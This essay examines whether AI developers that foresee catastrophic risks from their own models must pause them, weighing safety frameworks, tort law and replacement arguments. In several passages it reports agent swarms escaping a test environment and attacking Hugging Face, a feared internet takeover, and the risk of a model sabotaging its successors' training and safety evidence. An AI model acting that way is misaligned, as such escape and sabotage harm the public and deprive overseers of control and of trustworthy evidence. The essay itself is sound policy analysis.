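# Whether AI developers who foresee catastrophic risks must hold back their own models: duties, pause clauses and enforcement

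## What AI developers have warned of and what they have promised

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. In 2023 the heads of all three said publicly that AI might lead to human extinction, and all three companies have since published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Some of these policies have included a promise not to train a model further, or not to release it, until certain protections are in place. These warnings and promises raise the question of what a company owes the public when it foresees a catastrophe from its own product and continues to build it.

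### The warnings

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its many signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no Meta executives did, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the web forum LessWrong.

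The one-sentence statement contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no account of how it would come about, and no commitment by anyone. A "global priority" is a priority for the world, so a signatory could sincerely hold to it while changing nothing at his own company. The signatures do show that these three men have known of the possibility since May 2023 at the latest.

The warnings of autumn 2026 are more specific, partly because they followed real incidents. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm, equally out of line with its makers' intentions, could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm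 might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, though he gave no probability for this. He added that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

OpenAI is working toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help. In September it admitted that it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way" there (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026). It also reported strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The same weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory.

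Hassabis gave a milder warning at a summit in Dublin in October. He called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" and said that bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He also said that AI systems are not yet powerful enough to cause major damage.

Skeptics reply that a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and may be hoping for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture. This suspicion is a fair reason to give the companies' warnings less weight as evidence that the danger is real, but a developer that warned of a risk, even for commercial reasons, cannot later claim that it did not foresee it.

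### From training to release

A pause can fall at several points in the life of a model, and it protects against different things at each.

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a vast amount of text, code and other data through the model and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that material well. This can take months on many thousands of specialized chips. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, so theft is a danger long before a product goes on sale.

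Developers test their models through evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure particular abilities, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI (2023) promised to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. It also planned to test versions tuned for a particular misuse, with no protections in place, to see the worst case. Testing during training allows a developer to pause the run after a bad result, rather than only keep the finished model out of use.

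Developers also use models internally for their own research and engineering, often before the public can use them, which outsiders easily overlook. Kahn reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor, and its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for those agents. A promise that covers only release does not restrict this work. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats heavy use inside AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by a model, because a model there could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence that people use to judge its safety.

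A developer can release a model by giving access to selected partners, offering it to everyone through its own servers (general release), or publishing the weights. It can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

Companies held back at several of these points in 2026:

- In April Anthropic withheld the release of Mythos Preview, a model able to find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities, as Goldstein recounts in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026).
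- After the Hugging Face attack OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, which Kahn (2026) reported in an August newsletter.
- Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.
- In November Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, in a decision that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

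People call all of these pauses. Anyone judging such a claim has to ask which activity stopped and which carried on.

### Frameworks, thresholds and "if-then" promises

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will find and handle catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of mass death, vast economic damage or loss of human control over AI, but each company and each law sets its own threshold. Anthropic's current policy refers to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and deliberately adopts no statutory definition. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe,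 new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The two definitions could well differ on whether to include a slow harm that builds up through many small failures.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must act. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, or guarding its weights against theft. An "if-then" commitment requires the developer to have the matching safeguards in place if a model crosses the threshold.

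One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The matching safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content), controls on who may be exempt from them, and stronger security. Anthropic activated these safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025.

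If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer must stop work or break its promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's original 2023 policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A pause clause is the part of a commitment that sets out when work must stop and what allows it to resume.

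OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing around the start of September 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity.

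Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for binding itself to such a policy. It wanted to force itself to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and it hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that legislators would learn from it. It reports that much of this worked, citing the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, although the dates are consistent with it. The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

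The condition can be the weak part of an if-then commitment, especially when outsiders cannot measure whether it has been met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause in AI development because he believes that safe AI is possible, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has the form of an if-then commitment, but it depends on a change in what Anthropic believes, and nobody outside the company can tell whether that has happened.

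### The promises in order of date

The oldest promise in the record is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) before OpenAI did. According to the news site index.vn, the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside.

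| Date | Who | Promise or change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI | Promises in its Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that nears AGI first |
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Make voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust, including testing before release |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Issues the first RSP, with a promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards |
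| December 2023 | OpenAI | Issues the Preparedness Framework, with limits on both deployment and further development |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Promise at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below set thresholds |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Rewrites its framework around High and Critical, and allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
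| February 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrites the RSP, separating what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes new principles that omit the Charter's promise to step aside |
| September 2026 | AI companies and the White House | Sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Delays the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

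The 2018 Charter made a rival's progress a reason for OpenAI to stop competing, but the two rewrites made rivals' conduct a reason to weaken commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a rival was careless, and in February 2026 Anthropic cited the conduct of other developers as its reason for no longer promising to meet the strictest standards alone. The last entry records Anthropic's announcement of a delay it had already decided on, rather than a promise.

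### Duty, promise and enforcement

People arguing over this record often treat three separate questions as one. Suppose testers find that a new model can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon, and that the filters against such requests do not yet work.

A company that has never published anything about safety or promised to hold back may still have a duty not to release the model. Whether it does depends on what the company foresees, how bad the harm would be and what holding back would achieve. Public warnings are proof of foresight, but a company that has given none is not exempt. Meta's executives did not sign the 2023 statement, but if building such a model creates a duty, Meta has that duty as much as the companies whose leaders signed.

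A developer's promise not to release a dangerous model may add to any duty it already has. The promise sets in advance how much risk is too much, and it gives grounds for complaint to people who relied on it, such as employees who took a job because of it or officials who saw less need for a law. How much it adds is less clear when both Anthropic and OpenAI call their frameworks "living" documents and keep the power to revise them. A revision can withdraw a promise, but not a duty that never depended on the promise. Evidence that Anthropic broke its word may therefore not be evidence that it breached such a duty, and the reverse is also true.

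The absence of a law does not settle whether a developer has a duty to hold back its models, and whether anyone can enforce such a duty is a separate question. Courts, regulators, directors and the company's own staff might enforce it, but what each can do depends on the form the obligation takes. Anthropic, for example, now publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not as hard commitments. Outsiders can see whether it meets them, but it has promised only to grade its progress openly. Anthropic notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call on frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A rule that a company must publish a framework does not by itself require the framework to contain a pause clause.

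## Deciding whether a foreseen risk creates a duty to hold back

The argument for a duty to hold back that does not depend on any promise or statute has four premises:

1. The developer foresees, or ought to foresee, that a model could do grave harm.
2. Its own act (training the model, using it or releasing it) would contribute to that harm.
3. It can refrain from the act, or make the act less risky.
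4. The people exposed to the risk have not consented to it.

Therefore the developer must hold back, unless it has a good enough reason to go ahead.

The "unless" matters because the rest of the argument also applies to driving, which few people think is wrong. A motorist knows that a car can kill a pedestrian, would contribute to such a death by driving, could stay at home, and has never asked the pedestrian's permission. If the premises hold, a developer must justify going ahead but doesn't necessarily have to stop, and most of the disagreement is about whether the justification is good enough.

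*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also places the burden of proof on developers, but for a different reason. It argues that general intelligence may have been a bad bet in evolutionary terms, so anyone who builds more of it needs a positive reason, even if they can make the new systems share human values. The evolutionary claim is speculative, but developers would need a reason even without it, because they are exposing people to a grave risk without asking them.

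### Testing the premises

Foresight comes in degrees. The executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement foresaw that AI in general might be catastrophic, which is much less specific than foreseeing that a particular model will help somebody make a weapon. An evaluation in which the model gives a novice usable instructions for making one is much better evidence of that specific risk, because it concerns that model.

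It is also unclear whose estimate of the risk should count. According to a review in Jotwell, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek finds fault with both obvious answers. If only the actor's own belief counts, nobody can blame a person who believed the risk was low because he ignored evidence that it was high. If only the objective frequency of the event counts, the answer depends on which past events one counts. A man's chance of dying on the road, for example, differs according to whether one treats him as an American male or as a cautious driver. There have been no AI catastrophes to count. A workable standard between the two is what a competent developer would conclude from the evidence that it has or could readily get, so a developer could not escape the standard by skipping tests.

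The premise about contribution is harder to establish when someone else does the harm. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California set out the traditional rule that people owe care to anyone whom their own conduct foreseeably endangers. They usually have no duty to control another person's conduct, unless they have a special relationship with that person or with the victim. If an AI agent attacks a network on its own, the attack falls under the developer's own conduct, since no other person chose it. A terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen is a separate wrongdoer, although the developer supplied the means and may have tested for exactly this use.

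OpenAI has relied on this distinction between its own conduct and a user's in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense is more plausible when a user hides a plan than when a developer has measured a dangerous ability in its own model. A developer may also argue that its contribution makes no difference because a rival would supply the same thing, but this argument depends on facts about competitors.

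The pauses of 2026 showed that a developer can hold back, but it may not be able to continue safely. OpenAI admitted in September that it does not know how to get safely all the way to self-improving AI. If that is still true when the company reaches the dangerous stage, it will be able to reduce the risk only by holding back.

Accepting terms of service is hardly consent to the risk of a pandemic, and a catastrophe would also affect people who have never used AI. Yet if everyone exposed to a risk had to consent to it, almost all activity would have to stop. Steigleder (2012) makes this point in *Risk and Rights* against an unqualified right not to be exposed to risk, and proposes principles that also take account of the rights of the people who impose risks.

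The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a different solution in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows others to override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving arguably meets this condition, since most pedestrians also travel by road, everyone gets food and medicine by road, and the same traffic laws bind all drivers. Frontier AI is a more doubtful case. A developer would have to show that each person exposed benefits on balance, including a farmer who never uses its product, and not only that total benefits exceed total harms. It would also have to explain why it is fair for a few companies to choose the level of risk for everyone else.

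Madeleine Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk more harm than people could realistically repair, partly because those who decide about risks are unsure both of the facts and of the right moral principle. Any such rule needs a limit, since a death on the road can't be repaired either. But a society survives a road death and can change its traffic laws in response, whereas nobody could correct the mistake after human extinction. Hayenhjelm's principle therefore applies more strongly to the risks that developers have warned of than to most others.

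### Foreseen harm, intended harm and recklessness

No frontier developer intends a catastrophe, and many people feel that this makes a moral difference. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, makes this intuition precise by permitting some harms as side effects that it would forbid as means. In the standard example, a pilot who bombs a munitions plant, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, may act rightly, but a pilot who kills the same number of civilians to terrorize the rest does not.

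On the usual formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes, a person may cause a foreseen harm only under four conditions:

- The act is good or neutral in itself.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the harm.

A developer working on a model for medicine or software easily meets the conditions about intention and means, so whether it may proceed depends on whether the benefit is large enough to justify the risk of harm. A harm is not excused just because it was foreseen rather than intended. For example, a doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he sincerely aims only to relieve the pain. The encyclopedia also endorses the political philosopher Michael Walzer's argument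 that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to keep the harm small. A developer that foresees a catastrophe and will not accept even a short delay to make it less likely fails this requirement, whatever its aims.

Some developers say that they build dangerous AI to make AI safer, which resembles risky surgery more than bombing. According to the encyclopedia, a surgeon does intend to put the patient at risk, because the operation is the means of removing a greater risk. The operation is justified because the same patient would be worse off without it and normally agrees to it. A developer that reasons like the surgeon therefore has to show that the world would be in more danger if it stopped, and it does not have the consent of the people it puts at risk.

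Critics of double effect argue that the proportionality condition is vague, and that once someone spells it out, other principles determine the answer. That seems right for AI, because the doctrine establishes that lack of intent alone doesn't excuse a foreseen harm, but doesn't explain how a developer should weigh harm against benefit.

In law, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustified risk, whereas a negligent person may have failed to notice one. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), a case about gross negligence, a driver saw a frozen patch on a lakeside road at night, took it for water and skidded into a tree. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found that his mistake was not reckless, whether or not it was negligent. A developer that has published a warning about its own product cannot say that it failed to notice the risk.

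Recklessness requires both awareness of a risk and a lack of justification for taking it. A surgeon knows that the patient may die but is not reckless, because the risk is justified. A developer's public warning is therefore good evidence that it knew of the risk, but no evidence that it was wrong to take it. Plaintiffs tend to allege both at once. The family of Adam Raine, who sued OpenAI over his suicide, accuse the company of "conscious disregard for foreseeable risks", according to Nolo's *Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for User Suicide*. To succeed with such an accusation in a catastrophe case, a plaintiff would need some way to tell justified risks from unjustified ones.

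### The Learned Hand test

The best-known method comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In January 1944 a barge named the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had left the evening before. Tugs nearby could have kept her afloat if anyone had been on board to see that she was leaking. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand asked whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard, and answered with three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

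B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours and so had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

Applying the test to a pause means using the *reduction* in the probability of disaster from pausing, rather than the whole probability. Amodei has warned that a hijacking of the internet might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose the harm would be 200 billion dollars, and a delay spent on better safeguards would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.5% to 0.4%. The expected saving is 0.001 × 200 billion dollars, or 200 million dollars, so the developer ought to delay if doing so costs less than that.

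The answer moves in direct proportion to the probability:

| Cut in the chance of a $200 billion harm | Most that the delay may cost |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | $20 billion |
| 1 percentage point | $2 billion |
| 0.1 percentage point | $200 million |
| 0.01 percentage point | $20 million |
| 0.001 percentage point | $2 million |

A delay costing $500 million is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. Nobody can measure that risk so finely. Two careful people's estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, in which case one would approve a delay costing up to $2 billion and the other would stop at $20 million.

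The table is also based on the assumption that the developer uses the delay to reduce the risk. If it waits six weeks and then releases the same model with the same safeguards into an equally unprepared world, it has only postponed the risk, so the delay has almost no value under this test.

The arithmetic has another problem when the risk is extinction. At an assumed 10 million dollars per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of 80 quadrillion dollars, so reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 80 billion dollars. Even a tiny probability, which nobody could confirm or rule out, would then justify an enormous delay. One can accept this result or take it as a sign that the formula doesn't apply to risks this large, but either way the result depends on a guess about probability.

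Hand came to share these doubts. In *Moisan* he wrote that the possible injuries cannot be measured even approximately, that statistics for their probability are never available, and that all attempts to calculate are therefore "illusory". He thought the formula was useful, if at all, for showing which factor matters most in a given case. The legal scholar Richard Wright found that Hand mentioned the test in only eleven opinions and never used it to settle whether someone had been negligent. Wright adds that courts in general seldom mention it and rely instead on the rights and relationships of the people involved. A judge or jury may therefore still find a developer negligent even if it passes its own Hand calculation.

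*The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the California Law Review, describes how Ford in the 1970s defended leaving an 11-dollar safety feature out of its Pinto, a car prone to deadly explosions. Ford put the total cost of the feature at 137 million dollars and the benefit in avoided damages at 49.5 million, but a jury still found the company negligent. The article also lists familiar complaints that the Hand formula puts a price on life, ignores differences in income and people's aversion to risk, and doesn't account for whether the people exposed to a risk agreed to it.

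The article objects that adding everything up conceals who bears the burden. It proposes first comparing the person who would bear the heaviest burden from the precaution with the person who stands to lose most without it. For the Pinto, that means comparing a few dollars with a chance of burning to death. The comparison is less clear for a pause in AI. If the cost is lost revenue spread over many shareholders, the comparison favors delay even more strongly than the totals do. But if the delayed model would have helped find a drug, the heaviest burden may fall on a patient who dies waiting for it.

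In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson argues more generally that multiplying probability by harm does not capture everything that matters about a risk. The Hand test is still worth applying to a proposed pause, because the developer must state the burden of the delay, how the time would reduce the risk and how large a reduction it expects. Outsiders can then challenge each answer.

### Whether a warning discharges the duty

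The facts of *Tarasoff* are a good test of whether a developer has done its part by telling everyone about the danger. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the therapist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist informed the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody told Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

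The court in *Tarasoff* held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient seriously threatens another person must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the person, telling the police or doing something else. The therapists had already alerted the police, but the court still allowed Tarasoff's parents to pursue their claim. A warning or a call to the police satisfies the duty only if it was a reasonable way to protect the person threatened.

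A warning might have protected Tarasoff because she could have stayed away from Poddar, but the public has no similar way to avoid an engineered pandemic. Some recipients can act on a warning. For example, software companies can fix a flaw before attackers find it, and legislators can pass a law. A general statement that AI may end the world gives nobody a comparable chance to protect themselves. Unlike the therapist, the developer is also a source of the danger, and warning people about an act that might kill them does not give anyone the right to do it. According to the Stanford encyclopedia's discussion of bombing, the laws of war similarly require an attacker to take all feasible precautions for civilians as well as give them effective advance warning.

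Whether a warning increases the duty is harder to decide. Justice Stanley Mosk, who wrote separately in *Tarasoff*, agreed that the parents had a claim only because the therapists had predicted the violence. He objected to holding a therapist liable for failing to predict violence, because psychiatric predictions of it were so unreliable. A developer that has openly predicted catastrophe would fall within even Mosk's narrow rule, but its duty is no greater than that of a rival that knew as much but kept quiet.

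*Tarasoff* is an analogy here, and courts have not extended it to catastrophic risk from AI. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, reports that 29 US states impose a duty on therapists to warn or protect, 17 more permit disclosure, and four recognize no such duty. Lior proposes a limited version of this duty for AI companies when they have dangerous users. One of her examples is the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which nine people died, including the attacker. OpenAI had suspended the attacker's account in June 2025 and decided not to tell the police. The province has since sued, alleging that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

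Lior notes that a duty to warn becomes awkward when there is no identifiable victim, and some courts have required a close link between the danger and a particular person. A therapist, for example, needs to know whom to warn. The difficulty is less serious for a duty to hold back, because a developer can withhold a model without knowing who would otherwise die.

### Objections

In *Tarasoff*, the court imposed a duty on therapists to protect people endangered by their patients, even though it accepted that violence is difficult to predict. The American Psychiatric Association had argued that therapists' predictions of violence were more often wrong than right, much as many people now argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are far too uncertain to oblige anyone to act. The court reasoned that an unnecessary warning does little harm compared with the loss of a life. It protected therapists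 by requiring only the skill that is normal in their profession, so proof in hindsight that they judged wrongly does not establish negligence.

The court had recently required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before the state could commit a person as a mentally disordered sex offender. It saw no inconsistency with a duty to warn, because a warning does not take away anyone's liberty. An uncertain forecast can therefore justify a mild step without justifying a drastic one. Pausing an AI model lies somewhere between, since it can cost a great deal of money but imprisons nobody. Uncertainty is also a reason to wait when the harm is irreversible, because a developer can release a withheld model later but can never recall published weights.

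Pausing a model until its risks are known makes sense only if the developer can learn about them while waiting, and Anthropic's long biology trial settled little. A developer that paused on those terms might never resume, and uncertainty alone doesn't justify a permanent ban.

A second objection is that delay also causes deaths. If a model would speed up medical research, some patients will die because it arrived late, and they did not consent to that either. The objection is sound, and the calculation should include these deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would save 1,000 lives a week, so a six-week delay would lead to 6,000 deaths. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused only if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.06 percentage points. With these figures, a sincere developer could decide for or against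 the delay.

Two facts usually strengthen the case for caution. First, the benefits are also forecasts, often made by the company that hopes to sell the model, and deserve as much skepticism as the risks. Second, a developer can often restrict dangerous uses without withholding the model entirely. It can give medical researchers access through its own servers while keeping the model from the general public, or block only help with pathogens. Lives lost to delay, which count fully against a total stop, are a much weaker objection to a narrow restriction that lets medical work continue.

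A more practical objection is that if critics use a company's warnings against it, other companies will learn to keep quiet about risks or avoid finding out about them. Lior sees this danger in her own proposal, since an overbroad duty might lead AI companies to stop monitoring their users to avoid knowledge that would create an obligation. She expects that courts would reject such willful blindness.

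In principle, the answer is to base the duty on what a developer knows *or ought to know*, so that a company gains nothing by staying silent. That raises the question Mosk asked about psychiatry, which is whose standards determine what it ought to know. The question is somewhat easier to answer for AI than it was for psychiatry, because several developers run similar tests for biological and cyber abilities, and one that ran none would stand out. In practice, however, a company can still benefit from silence, because outsiders prove what it knew from its publications and internal messages, and writing less down makes that harder. The objection is therefore partly right. It justifies making testing and disclosure compulsory for everyone and counting candor in a company's favor, but not excusing what a company does after it has given the warning.

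### Stopping and lesser duties

People who reject a duty to pause often accept that a developer must do something. Several weaker duties follow from the same four premises, and they need less evidence because they demand less of the developer. We can return to the example of a model that may be able to guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon.

A developer has a duty to test its model as soon as the danger is plausible, because tests cost little compared with training the model and the developer cannot judge what other duties it has without them. It also has a duty to disclose the test results when they would let others protect themselves or judge its decision. This duty excludes details that would help an attacker, so a company might tell a government exactly what the model can do and give the public a summary.

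If the tests show real danger, the developer has a duty to reduce the risk with safeguards. Walzer's argument about side effects requires this even of a developer with an excellent reason to continue. Where the danger comes from the whole industry, the developer may also have a duty to support regulation, or at least not to lobby against rules that it privately thinks necessary. But supporting regulation, like issuing a public warning, does not fulfill the duty to reduce the risk if the company omits a precaution that it could reasonably take alone.

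A developer that has done all of this still has a duty to stop if the remaining risk is more than it can justify to the people exposed. The duty covers only the activity that creates the risk. If the filters do not yet work, the developer may satisfy the duty by withholding general release until they do. If the risk is that someone could steal the weights, or that the model might sabotage the company's systems, withholding release does not help, and the developer has to stop training the model or stop using it internally.

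## Deciding what competitors change

A developer can accept that its model is dangerous but argue that withholding it would be useless, because a less careful rival would release a similar one and the public would be no safer, or even worse off. A developer that makes this replacement argument rejects the premise that its own act contributes to the harm. Some companies' safety policies now allow for the argument.

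### George the chemist

Philosophers discussed the argument long before frontier AI, often with weapons research in mind. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will continue without George, and that the man who would get the job instead would pursue the research with more zeal.

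If only outcomes matter, George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was wrong, because each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, and George can't be expected to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best outcome. The point about responsibility applies to both AI companies and researchers, while the point about commitments applies better to a researcher deciding where to work than to a company.

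Williams's story has only one vacancy, so if George takes the job, the zealous chemist does not get it. Nothing similar limits the number of companies that can release a dangerous model.

Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He was more willing than Williams to judge acts by their results, but he thought people accept the excuse too easily. In his best-known example, 100 bandits each steal a bowl of 100 beans from a different villager. The next week each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover held each bandit responsible for his fraction of the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that adds a little to the industry's total risk is responsible for the risk it adds. This approach does not help if someone else would have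 done exactly the same harm. In that case one has to consider side effects, such as how a refusal influences other people.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Two developers that each release a model able to wreck the same power grid are in much the same position. The principle is harder to apply when a rival would release its model only if the developer did not, because then only one company releases a model.

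### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. If the developer holds it back, there is an 80% chance that a rival will release a comparable model with weaker safeguards and a 3% risk. These invented numbers illustrate the assumptions the replacement argument depends on.

The first possibility is that the rival's model would replace the developer's own, as in George's case. Holding back then leaves a risk of 0.8 × 3%, or 2.4%, so releasing, with a risk of 2%, looks better. The risks are equal if the rival has a two-thirds chance of releasing, since 2/3 × 3% = 2%. If the chance is lower, holding back is safer.

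Now assume that the rival has an 80% chance of releasing its model whatever the developer does. Holding back still leaves a risk of 2.4%, but releasing adds the 2% risk from the developer's own model. If the two risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.976), or about 4.4%.

| What the developer's release does to the rival | Risk if it releases | Risk if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the rival from releasing | 2.0% | 2.4% |
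| Nothing | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Halves the rival's chance of releasing, to 40% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Halves the risk of the rival's model, to 1.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Halves both | 2.6% | 2.4% |

The argument therefore works only if a release makes rivals much less likely to release their own models or makes those models much safer. With these figures, a release would have to cut the rival's chance of releasing from 80% to below about 14%. If that chance stayed at 80%, the release would have to reduce the risk from the rival's model from 3% to roughly 0.5%.

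The risks may not be independent. A terrorist who needs help with a pathogen may need only one model, so a second adds less danger than the table assumes. But even if the risks overlap completely, so that the most dangerous model on the market sets the total, holding back lowers the total from 2.8% to 2.4%.

Complete substitution seems unlikely in the ordinary market, where people can subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the same time. It is more plausible for a contract that only one company can win, or for a system so powerful that its owner could stop everyone else from building another.

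The risk estimates are also suspect because the developer supplies them. If two companies each put their own risk at 2% and the other's at 3%, both will conclude that they should release, and at least one is wrong. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each company may keep going because it believes it is the more careful one. If the rival is just as careful, holding back leaves a risk of 1.6%. The replacement argument then fails even with complete substitution.

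Influence is the more serious half of the argument and the one Amodei relies on. He calls it a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its good practices attract staff, which pressures rivals to match them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. A company that raised several rivals' standards for years could do more good than the table shows, because the table covers only one rival and one release.

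But he also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Restraint can influence rivals too. If the developer's decision to hold back cut the rival's chance of releasing from 80% to 60%, the risk would be 1.8%. That is lower than the 2% risk from releasing, even if the rival's model were a complete substitute. A company that justifies a release by its influence on rivals should be able to name the practice it expects them to copy because of that release.

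### Why developers race

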